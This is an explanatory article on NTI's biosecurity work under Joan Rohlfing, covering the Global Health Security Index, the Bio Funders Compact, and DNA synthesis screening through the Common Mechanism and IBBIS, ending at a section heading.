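# Joan Rohlfing and NTI's biosecurity work as a model for governing dual-use technology

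## Joan Rohlfing, NTI and the problem of dual-use biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes. CNN founder Ted Turner and former US senator Sam Nunn started it in 2001, and Joan Rohlfing was its president and chief operating officer from January 2010 to June 2025. During her presidency, its biological programme, NTI | bio, scored countries on their readiness for outbreaks, developed a free tool for checking DNA orders and set up an organisation in Geneva to maintain the tool. NTI could not compel anyone to take part, so its record is a fair test of how far a private organisation can get in governing a technology that governments have not kept up with.

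### Why biology is hard to oversee

Suppose a university group working on a vaccine needs a particular viral gene. It can order the DNA from a supplier's website instead of extracting the gene from a sample of the virus. The group is using a *dual-use technology*: knowledge or tools that serve beneficial ends but that someone else could use to cause serious harm. The laboratory's gloves, sealed cabinets and filtered air are part of *biosafety*, which prevents accidents with biological agents. Its locked freezers and checks on who may handle samples are part of *biosecurity*, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. The DNA order is a *chokepoint*, a stage that most users of a technology must pass through and where a check is therefore practical. Most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA, so a supplier who checks orders can catch a problem before shipping the DNA.

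Douglas Friedman, who ran an American research consortium for engineering biology, pointed out in NTI's *Instituting Biosecurity Investment* (2018) that most academic training covers biosafety, which deals with accidents, and only occasionally biosecurity, which deals with misuse. Law has a similar gap. NTI noted in a proposal on research funding that many countries control the possession of dangerous pathogens but give no guidance on judging an experiment that would make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

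Governments also face a fragmented field. NTI's early brochure *Biosecurity Innovation & Risk Reduction Initiative* describes life scientists who prize open data and open publication, a growing number of companies, and national policies that are mostly voluntary and often leave out the private sector. Only a handful of countries had adopted any oversight of dual-use research. NTI raises money to address these problems, so it has an interest in describing them this way, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that discovery was outpacing international arrangements, which were outdated and short of resources. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* calls the U.S. federal approach outdated and says each agency runs its own safety and security measures.

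### Rohlfing's career and the division of credit

Rohlfing's own field is nuclear policy. According to NTI, she began in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where she worked on strategic forces, and then joined the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. At the Department of Energy she directed the Office of Nonproliferation and National Security and advised the secretary. In 1999 and 2000, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, she advised the US ambassador in New Delhi. She was on the small team that worked out NTI's mission in 2000, and she ran its programmes and operations for nine years before becoming president. According to NTI's announcement, she left in June 2025 to start Triastron with her son. The company builds technology to prevent nuclear war.

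In biology, Rohlfing set priorities, got new projects started and managed the organisation from day to day, while specialists designed and ran the projects. Margaret Hamburg, a physician who later headed the US Food and Drug Administration, led NTI's first biological programme. Beth Cameron, a biologist who had worked on global health security at the White House, led NTI | bio when its main biotechnology initiative began in 2018. Jaime Yassif arrived in 2019 and ran several of the governance projects. She was then promoted to head of the whole programme, as NTI announced in *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, and held that post until the end of 2025. She had earlier managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to her biography in U.S. Congress' *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021). The working papers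 also list specialists as authors. Carter, Morse and Yassif (2019), for example, drafted a list of good practices for laboratories in *Proposed Global Norms for Microbiology, Synthetic Biology, and Emerging Biotechnologies*.

Rohlfing may have brought to biology a way of working that NTI had already tried on nuclear problems. In a 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she said that NTI differs from most of its peers because it carries out its ideas, first as pilots and then at scale. Her example was a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that fear losing their supply of reactor fuel and might otherwise build their own enrichment plants. NTI put up $50 million to draw in twice as much from governments, then spent about ten years winning political support at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now owns and manages the reserve in Kazakhstan.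 NTI | bio later followed a similar course with DNA screening, from a prototype to a permanent institution. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that was Rohlfing's doing and how much was her colleagues'.

### What she has said about biology and AI

Rohlfing (2021) gave the fullest statement of her views on biology in *AMA*, where she answered questions in December 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation. She named biological risks, nuclear risks, climate change and AI as the most immediate catastrophic threats. She argued that no state can reduce them alone or shield itself from the consequences, so they call for global cooperation that draws on the "whole of society". She doubted that incremental solutions would bring change fast enough.

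Her answers about biotechnology make that broad appeal more specific. Publishers, academics, companies and funders all want research to succeed, but their near-term priorities differ, so each needs a reason to use a safeguard. When a reader asked whether technical or policy work matters more in biosecurity, she called the two "inextricably linked." She cited a finding of the 2021 Global Health Security Index, NTI's scoring of national preparedness, that 94% of countries had no national oversight measures for dual-use research. No international body treated the governance of bioscience as its top priority either. Her point was that somebody has to make sure tools get used, since even a good screening program has no effect at a supplier that never installs it.

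She said much less about governing AI, which she discussed in the forum session almost entirely in connection with nuclear weapons. NTI and a partner had applied machine learning to trade records to help detect illicit nuclear trade, and she hoped for a verification system built on the same idea. She also addressed the dangers, pointing to an NTI report that recommended nuclear-armed states declare what role human operators will keep in their weapon systems.

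Rohlfing's 80,000 Hours interview adds little. She recorded it on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and deliberately kept to nuclear matters. She mentioned biosecurity as a programme that took "about half of our bandwidth" and AI as a tool for monitoring weapons production, but offered no view on how to govern AI. Rohlfing did not argue in either source that NTI's biological work is a model for governing AI, so any such argument has to rest on what the organisation did.

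### From disease surveillance to experiments of concern

NTI's biological work began with tracking disease outbreaks. In November 2002 it joined Search for Common Ground, another Washington nonprofit, in bringing together health officials and academics from Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority. *Enhanced Surveillance for Detection and Management of Infectious Diseases* recounts that the participants first shared data on *Salmonella* in food and later moved on to other diseases, including pandemic influenza. The Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance held its first training in 2004 and was formalized in 2007. *The Evolution and Expansion of Regional Disease Surveillance Networks* dates the founding to 2003, which may be because technical staff were working together informally well before the consortium had a secretariat. NTI credits Rohlfing with a strategic role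 in creating the consortium.

For its other early project, which dealt with research itself, NTI funded a study by a committee of the US National Academies, published in 2004 as the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh the risks and benefits of a proposed experiment before it took place. It identified seven categories of "experiments of concern", defined by what an experiment would make possible, and proposed a review for any experiment in these categories.

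The procedure relied on biosafety committees that already reviewed work with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have cut and recombined) at some 400 American institutions. Researchers would tick one more box on the form they already submitted to say whether their project fell into a category of concern. The local committee would clear most projects and send the difficult ones to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health. The National Research Council wanted this check at the start of a project because, by the time a scientist submits a paper, colleagues have often heard the results at conferences. It left the review of publications to scientists and journals because it feared that vague government restrictions would damage biodefence research more than the occasional dangerous paper would.

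The categories had a lasting but limited influence. NTI wrote in September 2026 that they had informed US oversight and that federal policies still call for assessing what a project's results could make possible. But NTI had noted in an earlier proposal on research funding that the United States applied the categories only to work with specific agents. The committee had also warned that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted similar ones, and fourteen years later most had not.

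### Five proposals and what became of them

NTI responded by launching the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 29 October 2018, with money from Open Philanthropy. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative Launch* (2018) records that the participants came from genomics, virology, security, bioethics, research funding and publishing. They took up five proposals for people outside government, each relying on a different incentive.

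- **A common mechanism for screening DNA orders.** Suppliers would share one tool and one set of standards. Screening would become simpler, and more of them would do it.
- **Investor incentives.** Investors already expect a new company to have a cybersecurity plan, and Friedman suggested they treat biosecurity the same way by reserving one percent of early funding for it. A company that raised $250,000 would have $2,500, enough for a few hours of a consultant's time. One that raised $20 million would have $200,000 and could hire someone.
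- **Standards for funders and publishers.** Scientists need grants and publications. If both depended on a risk assessment, researchers would think about misuse while they were still designing the experiment.
- **Insurance incentives.** Laboratories that followed good practice would pay lower premiums, and insurers would have a commercial reason to assess biological risks accurately.
- **A seal of approval.** Universities reward publication and companies reward profit, so NTI saw few incentives for restraint in either. DNA suppliers, journals and funders could change that by requiring a seal before they provided materials or services.

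In December 2021 Rohlfing said NTI was working on all five proposals "to different degrees". Two produced results. The screening proposal became the Common Mechanism, the tool that the Geneva organisation now distributes. The proposal on funders and publishers led to the Bio Funders Compact and, by NTI's account, to commitments from scientific publishers to screen risky findings before release. NTI's 2026 review of its achievements doesn't list a seal or anything from investors or insurers.

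The original papers suggest why. Three of the proposals needed somebody else to move first, while NTI and its technical partners could build a prototype screening tool themselves. NTI acknowledged that insurers were unlikely to set requirements without an agreed standard for assessing dual-use experiments, a worry companies had raised at a London meeting in June 2018. Friedman called it "an open question" whether his one percent proposal could work broadly, and wanted a leading investor or company to back a pilot. The seal needed gatekeepers willing to turn away customers or authors.

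The Compact is a more doubtful success. NTI launched it in June 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Its reasoning follows the 2004 study. Funders have the most leverage before research starts, yet many do no rigorous biosecurity review. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* commits signatories to reviewing proposals before funding them, checking afterwards that researchers follow good practice, and putting a named person or team in charge. Signatories also promise to write an implementation plan and share what they learn. NTI (2026) has since published guidance on reviewing proposals, asking funders to consider the type of work, the safety and security of the site, and the harm that an accident or misuse could do to a whole population.

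CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a new philanthropic fund, signed the Compact at the start, and NTI still listed only those three in August 2026. They were the funders who needed the least persuading, since they already work to prevent epidemics and CEPI's chief executive had been a member of BIRRI from its early days. Larger funders have shown interest. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Kavli Foundation and Open Philanthropy attended the first Bio Funders Forum in October 2024 (NTI, 2024), but none of them has signed. The Compact has given willing funders a procedure, but the bodies that pay for most of the world's biology have not yet joined.

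In 2021 Rohlfing said that "limited team resources", both people and money, held BIRRI back, and that NTI had to choose among many gaps it could work on. Two months later she told 80,000 Hours that the whole organisation had about 60 staff. It had also lost an anonymous donor who had been giving roughly $15 million a year. The donor had left the nuclear field, but the loss affected NTI's operating budget.

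She wrote on the forum that strong relationships take time to build and that without them a project ends as a "one-off" solution, so money would not have solved everything. She expected the Geneva organisation to open in 2022, but it opened in February 2024.

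## Measuring what governments have not done: the Global Health Security Index

While BIRRI looked for ways to get scientists, companies and funders to act, NTI was also recording what governments had not done. Its Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. NTI published the first edition in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Economist Impact, a research business within the Economist Group. COVID-19 appeared a few months later and tested the scores.

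### From public documents to a score

Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) sets out the questionnaire behind the index's second edition. Researchers answered 171 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public sources such as laws, government websites, academic publications and news reports. Most are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a law on overseeing research with especially dangerous pathogens. Others have several levels. For example, a country gets 3 if it requires a drug test, a background check and a psychological test before people can enter places that hold dangerous biological materials, and 1 if it requires only one of those checks.

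The researchers then convert every answer to a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Here x is the country's result on that question. The risk of social unrest, for example, is scored from 0 to 4, with 4 the safest, so a country with a 3 gets 75. The index groups related questions into subindicators, subindicators into indicators, and indicators into six categories. Three categories cover preventing an outbreak, detecting and reporting it, and responding quickly. The other three cover the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's risk environment, which includes political stability, infrastructure and public trust. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, and countries are ranked by that score.

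Dual-use research is one of six indicators in one of six categories, so it accounts for a thirty-sixth of the total score, or fewer than three points out of 100. A country can therefore rank near the top with almost no oversight of such research.

NTI and its partners have changed the method with each edition:

| Edition | Countries | Indicators | Questions | Default weights | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
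| 2019, global | 195 | 34 | 140 | Set by experts | Yes |
| 2021, global | 195 | 37 | 171 | Equal for each category | Yes |
| 2026, Africa | 54 | 38 | 190 | Equal for each category | No |

The weights changed in response to the pandemic. In 2019 the experts had given less weight to health systems and the risk environment, and both then proved very important. Economist Impact decided that nobody yet knew which capacities mattered most, so it weighted the categories equally. Equal weighting is also a judgement, since it gives a country's compliance with international norms the same importance as its health system. Users who disagree can change the weights in a spreadsheet and see how the ranking changes.

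The average score in 2021 was 38.9, according to NTI's *2021 Global Health Security Index Finds All Countries Remain Dangerously Unprepared* (2021). The United States came first with 75.9. In the previous three years, 155 of the 195 countries had set aside no national money for epidemic preparedness outside an emergency.

The 2021 edition is still the latest global one. In July 2026 NTI, now working with Brown University's Pandemic Center instead of Johns Hopkins, released an edition covering only Africa. The African average rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026). These African averages are not comparable with the 2021 world average of 38.9. The GHS Index's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the researchers rescaled both years' scores against the 54 African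 countries only.

### Public sources, rankings and plans on paper

The World Health Organization (WHO) supports two other ways of measuring preparedness. Governments grade their own performance in an annual self-assessment. Outside experts can also visit a country to carry out a Joint External Evaluation, which can uncover information that isn't published online, but only if the government invites them.

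Using public sources avoids both problems and lets anyone repeat the research. Economist Impact also wanted to spare officials another round of reporting and give governments a reason to publish the information they have. But a country may score too low if its government websites are poor or it keeps its biosecurity rules secret. Some information is rarely public, such as how long a government takes to respond after detecting an emergency.

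In 2021, Economist Impact tried to catch mistakes by sending its draft answers to the embassies and UN missions of all 195 countries and giving them two months to reply. Nineteen countries replied, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom was among them. Those that replied could change a score only by pointing to public evidence. For the 2026 edition, universities in Tunisia and South Africa reviewed the answers with Brown, so the review didn't depend on embassies replying.

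The index team argued in 2020 that ranking countries attracts the press and puts pressure on governments. It pointed to NTI's earlier index of nuclear security, which it credited with encouraging ten countries to remove or dispose of highly enriched uranium between 2012 and 2016. It is hard to know how much the scores contributed to those decisions. The comparison also makes the health index seem more useful than it is, because a government can ship away a stock of uranium, but a low rank across 171 questions gives a health minister little idea where to begin. The African edition drops the ranking. The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) says a country's position matters less than what it has and what it needs to improve.

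Most of the questions are about capacity, meaning whether a plan, a law or a laboratory exists. For the 2021 index, researchers gave partial credit for a plan that covered only COVID-19, which helped separate lasting preparation from emergency measures. But a published plan still earns points even if no one could carry it out.

### The 94% finding

The most useful result for NTI's work on dual-use research came from the 2021 edition, in which researchers found no national oversight of such research in 94% of countries. They found no law or regulation, no responsible agency and no evidence that anyone had assessed the research. That leaves about a dozen countries with anything in place. The GHS Index's *Global preparedness* reports a world average of 2.6 out of 100 for dual-use research, compared with 18.7 for biosecurity, 20.9 for biosafety and 63.3 for immunisation.

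The figure is probably more reliable than many others in the index, because a government can hardly hide a law that university scientists have to obey, whereas it might hide its rules for guarding a pathogen store. A government could still have reviewed some research without publishing anything. The figure also counts each country equally, so Tuvalu weighs as much as China, and it doesn't measure what share of the world's riskiest experiments takes place without oversight.

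Rohlfing cited the finding in her forum answers the month the edition appeared, alongside the lack of a lead international body for bioscience. Together, the two gaps make a case for a new institution, and NTI was already planning the one that became IBBIS, in Geneva. One weakness in the argument is that the 94% figure is about missing national rules, and a private body cannot pass laws. It can supply standards and tools that make laws easier to write, but somebody still has to persuade governments to pass them.

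Africa is the only region that NTI and its partners have measured again since 2021, so it offers the best evidence on whether publishing gaps helps to close them. In 2021 no African country had an agency responsible for overseeing dual-use research. By 2026 Djibouti, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Seychelles and Uganda had one. None of the 54 countries had a law requiring oversight, and the average score was 1.85. At least seven had an active market in synthetic DNA, but none required suppliers to screen orders.

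Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, who chaired the expert group behind the African edition, said in its launch announcement that "what gets measured gets done." The results support him only in part. The average score for detection and reporting rose by 20 points, which the GHS Index report attributes to governments prioritizing it after COVID-19. South Africa raised its biosecurity score from 6 to 54. But the score for dual-use oversight barely changed, even though the researchers had measured it all along. Measurement seems to help most when a government already has a reason to act.

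### The test that COVID-19 provided

In an early check against pre-pandemic data, countries with higher scores had a lower burden of deaths from communicable diseases. This supports the index only weakly, because rich countries have fewer such deaths for many reasons besides preparedness.

The United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second in the 2019 index, but both suffered heavy losses in the pandemic. Bell and Nuzzo (2021), in *Global Health Security Index*, acknowledged that people generally saw the American response as extremely poor. They argued that some countries had the means to limit the disease but had leaders who chose not to use them, or a public that did not trust the government. The detailed 2019 scores had shown some of these weaknesses. The United States ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to healthcare and received zero for public confidence in government,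 but its strengths in other areas offset those results in the overall score.

Several early studies even found that better-prepared countries had more infections and deaths. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, argued that these comparisons were flawed in two ways.

One problem was that some countries counted their deaths less completely than others. Suppose country A has 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people and records all of them as COVID-19, while country B has 150 but records only 20 because it has few tests and poor death registration. B's reported death rate is then one-fifth of A's, although its excess death rate is higher. Because the index awards points for laboratories and surveillance, A is also likely to score higher, so the undercount makes good preparation look harmful. The other problem was that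 COVID-19 is most dangerous for old people, and richer countries tend to have older populations.

To deal with under-reporting, Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and covered 2020 and 2021. To deal with age, they took the American COVID-19 death rate for each age group and worked out how many people each country would have lost at those rates:

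mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate in age group × country's population in age group)

A ratio of 2 means a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American rates. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age correction, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the correction it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer people. Once the researchers adjusted for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

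That is a real improvement on the early studies, but still a modest result, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The risk environment category alone correlated more strongly than the overall score, at −0.59, as did government effectiveness, a single subindicator within that category, at −0.60.

The result also depends on the source of the death estimates. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with figures from the WHO and *The Economist*, the link between overall scores and deaths disappeared. In countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. The researchers suspect that the WHO and *Economist* models rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, but the favourable result then rests on modelled deaths in the places with the least data. Six of the eight authors were also connected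 to the index. Three worked at NTI, one had co-led the project, and two worked at the Gates Foundation, which helped fund the index. Ledesma and colleagues wrote that their analysis shows preparation to be "effective in reducing mortality", but a correlation between countries cannot establish that.

Geography explains some of the remaining confusion. A later analysis, which had no funding and no declared competing interests, separated 49 islands from 145 other jurisdictions. Outside the islands, higher scores were associated with lower age-adjusted excess mortality (a correlation of −0.53), and five extra points were associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people after adjustment for income. Among islands there was no clear relationship. Islands scored slightly lower on average than the other jurisdictions (35.0 against 38.9) but had far fewer excess deaths (59 per 100,000 against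 155). Many islands could close their borders and keep the virus out, which adds little to an index score. On one indicator, countries score higher if they have not restricted trade or travel because of disease, and outside the islands, higher scores on that indicator were associated with more deaths.

Separating the islands strengthens the case for the index but doesn't settle the dispute over death estimates. The mortality figures came from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME coordinates, so the two favourable results share a source.

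COVID-19 also did not test the index's questions on dual-use research, so it neither confirmed nor undermined the 94% finding. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between the dual-use indicator and deaths (a correlation of −0.12). There was little reason to expect one, because oversight of risky experiments is meant to prevent outbreaks and does little once a virus is spreading.

### Using the index to find gaps

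The rankings matched results poorly, which prompted a wider debate about what preparedness is. Ledesma and colleagues cite Manjari Mahajan's *Casualties of preparedness* (2021) as part of it. Some critics of the index objected that its questions favour rich countries and that biosecurity is not a priority for countries with more urgent health problems. The index team replied that scores correlate only weakly with income per person, though the correlation, 0.45, is not very weak. Its reply on biosecurity, that poorer countries would suffer badly from an accident or an attack, was better. The team also accepted that measures like its own are based on a technocratic view of outbreaks and probably miss many of the social and institutional reasons why health systems work.

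NTI's main reply is that the index was never supposed to predict outcomes. It lists the tools a country has, which can't show whether the country's leaders will use them. This is reasonable, but NTI has not kept to it. In the 2026 report, NTI opens a passage headed "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes" by noting that most countries with higher scores had lower pandemic death rates. If NTI uses outcomes to support the index, it also has to accept criticism based on them.

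In 2023, public health researchers made a stronger defence based on the purposes of such measures. A checklist shows whether governments have met their duties under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border health threats, and it shows donors where laboratories are missing. For either purpose, an item only has to be necessary for a good response, not sufficient. Governments can also hold each other to promises to build laboratories, but not to promises of good leadership or public trust.

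The index is therefore still useful for finding gaps, provided that each gap is worth closing. The scores alone cannot establish that, as the travel indicator shows, so the index's questions still have to be checked against evidence about what happens in outbreaks. The ranking is much harder to defend. New Zealand, which ranked below the United States but did far better in the pandemic, may be the best argument for ignoring it. Yet according to NTI, a senior health adviser to New Zealand's government called the 2019 index key to the country's successful response. That is one person's opinion, reported by the index's publisher, but it describes the right use of the index, which is to help a government find its own weak points.

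A user who wants to know whether a score is misleading can start with the written justification published for each answer. A zero may mean that a country lacks the law in question or only that the researchers didn't find it, and a recent Joint External Evaluation can help distinguish the two. The user can also look at the six category scores separately and then try different weights in the spreadsheet. If changing the weights moves a country far up or down the table, its rank depends more on the weights than on its preparedness.

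Changes in scores over time should be read with care, because the researchers rescore old editions whenever they revise the questions. For a few questions in the African edition, they assumed that a country without a capacity in 2026 had not had it in 2019 or 2021 either. But countries do lose capacities. For example, the number of African countries with public plans for measures such as distancing and closures fell from 32 in 2021 to 26 in 2026. If a country has lost a capacity, the assumption makes its earlier scores too low and hides the decline.

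## Building a screening tool and an institution to maintain it

As late as 2024, no country, in Africa or elsewhere, legally required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024). NTI set out to make these checks cheaper.

### Why NTI chose DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, before making or shipping the DNA. It needs the cooperation of several hundred suppliers, far fewer parties than a review of every risky experiment would involve. In 2006, a US advisory board recommended that the government concentrate on this stage, where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material.

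Some suppliers were also screening already. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists first synthesized poliovirus chemically. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol. The US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. NTI was therefore trying to spread a practice that the largest companies had already accepted, which is much easier than inventing one.

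The companies that had not accepted it had a commercial reason not to. If screening accounts for $5 of the price of a $100 order, a competitor that skips it can charge $95 and ship sooner. If cheaper manufacturing brings the price down to $50, the same $5 is a tenth of the price instead of a twentieth. NTI warned that falling prices were straining the voluntary system in this way.

A company that screens orders bears the whole cost, but everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower risk of an epidemic. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls this a classic free-rider problem. It adds that a supplier with weak checks may attract customers whose orders other suppliers would question. Fear of scandal gives companies a reason to screen, but a scandal would hurt the whole industry, so a company that cuts corners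 would bear only part of the harm.

### What the Common Mechanism does

NTI developed the Common Mechanism with technical experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. Its software, commec, compares an ordered sequence with public databases of DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins, then clears most orders and flags others for attention. The software comes with guidance to help suppliers establish who is buying the DNA and whether they have a legitimate use for it.

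A person at the supplier decides what to do about a flag. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes the equivalent step in the 2010 US guidance, which advised suppliers to follow up with the customer before filling a flagged order.

NTI and its partners designed the tool, commec, around the reasons suppliers gave for not screening. Many suppliers promise customers not to share their sequences, which may be trade secrets, so commec runs on the supplier's own computers. A supplier that already has a screening system can replace parts of the software with its own.

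The developers also designed the tool to flag only sequences linked to pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. This made international agreement easier and reduced false alarms, but Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that the tool covers only some of the sequences that could cause harm.

They also published the code, so people who want to defeat the checks can read it. Wheeler and colleagues argue that outsiders can test and improve open software, as they do in cybersecurity, and that wider use will outweigh the risk. Decades of experience support the first claim, but whether wider use outweighs the risk depends on how many suppliers adopt the tool.

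### The cost of a false alarm

Take a false alarm rate of 2%, a figure chosen for illustration and not a measured rate for commec. If a supplier receives 10,000 harmless orders, the software flags 200 of them:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

If there is also one dangerous order and the software catches it, the supplier has 201 flags, only one of which matters. At half an hour per flag, reviewing them all takes about 100 hours. Real attempts at misuse are probably much rarer. With one dangerous order among a million harmless ones, reviewers would face about 20,000 false alarms for each dangerous order, and people who have cleared thousands of flags in a row may stop looking carefully.

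A large supplier can hire specialists and keep them busy. A small one with 500 orders a year would get only ten flags, too few to justify a salary, but it would still need somebody who can tell a vaccine project from a threat. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a paper in favour of compulsory screening, similarly found that the software is generally cheap and that skilled human review is more expensive.

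The example also shows why checking sequences isn't enough. Some of the 200 harmless flags will be correct matches, such as a vaccine laboratory's order for a gene from a dangerous virus. A malicious customer could order the same gene, and no improvement in the software would distinguish the two orders. The supplier has to find out whether the customer works at a real laboratory, with a reason to need the gene and a safe place to handle it.

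### From a working group to Geneva

In 2020 a working group that NTI had convened with the World Economic Forum proposed a screening tool, the Common Mechanism, and called for an international body to house it. Such software needs constant upkeep because scientists keep discovering new sequences and governments revise their lists of regulated pathogens.

Margaret Hamburg, Jaime Yassif, their NTI colleague Hayley Severance and R. Alta Charo, a former NTI fellow, then made a broader case in the journal *Science and Diplomacy*, pointing to the same two gaps as Rohlfing, in national oversight and international leadership. They proposed the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI said would help research funders set standards, advise universities and companies on oversight, work with publishers on risky papers and draft proposals for governments.

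IBBIS launched in Munich on 15 February 2024, alongside the city's annual security conference. It had been planned to open in 2022, and the delay may be partly because experts were still designing the software in 2023. Piers Millett became the first executive director. The 13 members of the international advisory group came from 12 countries, including China, India, Pakistan and Zambia. Philanthropic donors paid the initial operating costs, and NTI (2024) expected the money to let IBBIS move beyond DNA screening within three years.

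That period ends in February 2027, and there is little sign of a wider remit. In March 2026 IBBIS listed six areas of work, all of which seem to concern DNA synthesis. NTI itself launched the Bio Funders Compact four months after IBBIS opened, although setting standards for funders was one of the original reasons for creating IBBIS. Concentrating on one problem is sensible for a small organisation, but it leaves most of the gap NTI described in its proposal without a dedicated institution.

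### The alternatives to a new organisation

Unlike IBBIS, a treaty could have obliged governments to act. The obvious place for one was the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Papers for its meetings mentioned the industry's screening protocol in 2009, 2012 and 2018, but no international rule followed. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (2026) attributes the general lack of global rules to slow negotiations between distrustful governments. Even if a treaty had succeeded, countries would have needed laws to put it into effect, and somebody would still have had to write the screening software.

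A UN body would have had more standing with governments. The WHO addressed screening in its 2022 guidance on responsible use of the life sciences, but it has many other duties. NTI presents IBBIS as a complement to the WHO and the UN's disarmament office, which is fair as long as those bodies have neither the staff nor the mandate to maintain a screening tool.

The IGSC was a stronger candidate, since its members understood the business and were based in seven countries, including China. But it had no full-time employees and no money to maintain its own database of pathogens. It had written a set of practices, but a small supplier would still have to turn them into a working system. A group of established companies is also badly placed to set rules for competitors that have not joined.

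The main argument against NTI keeping the tool was trust, although keeping it would have saved the cost of a second organisation, and NTI already had staff and donors. Earlier screening tools funded by the US government came out of defence and intelligence programmes, and export controls limited who could have them. A Washington nonprofit led by former American officials might have met the same suspicion in Beijing or New Delhi. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works at IBBIS, say the Swiss base was meant to avoid any appearance of alignment with one country.

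On balance, creating a separate organisation was a reasonable choice, though it left a small staff dependent on donors. In November 2026 Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building and promoting the tool, left to run the DNA security programme at Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund. She will still work on the same problem, but IBBIS has lost one of the people who knew the software best.

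### What IBBIS has done, and who uses the tool

IBBIS distributes commec and runs a DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which tries to get suppliers and experts to agree on definitions and minimum expectations. Participation is voluntary and, according to Zakaria and colleagues, uneven.

IBBIS has also worked on ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It was the first globally negotiated technical standard to include requirements for screening DNA orders. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a set of IBBIS slides (Peresson, 2025), describes the standard as giving an overview of the screening it expects but few details, and lists supplementary guidance among IBBIS's projects. In June 2026 ISO registered a proposal for a third part that would explain how to carry out the screening requirements. The proposal fits what IBBIS wanted,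 but ISO's entry (2026) doesn't name IBBIS, so its influence is uncertain. The new part would not create legal obligations or prescribe a particular tool.

IBBIS has done the most to show how large the gaps in DNA synthesis screening are. A copy of its Global DNA Synthesis Map preserved by Longterm Wiki covers more than 700 companies in 81 countries, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the companies, less than a tenth, have screening that an outsider can identify. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening.

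NTI had given a much more reassuring figure, estimating that IGSC members hold 80% of the market and concluding that about one order in five goes unscreened. The two figures are compatible if a few dozen large companies do most of the business, but NTI's conclusion is doubtful because market share is not the same as share of orders, and some companies outside the IGSC may screen too. The 80% is also suspiciously stable. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reports that the five founding companies claimed the same share of world capacity when they announced the consortium.

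These figures don't measure how many suppliers use the Common Mechanism, how many orders it checks, or how many of its users did not screen orders before adopting it. The last number matters most, because a company that replaces one adequate tool with another does little to improve safety.

There is a good reason for some of the silence, because a full public list of companies that screen would also reveal which ones don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, sets out goals for 2030 that include keeping it uncertain which suppliers don't screen and having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. With 700 suppliers, that would be more than 560, about eight times the number whose screening is publicly identifiable now. IBBIS could still publish totals without naming companies, and donors could reasonably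 ask it to.

### From voluntary practice to rules

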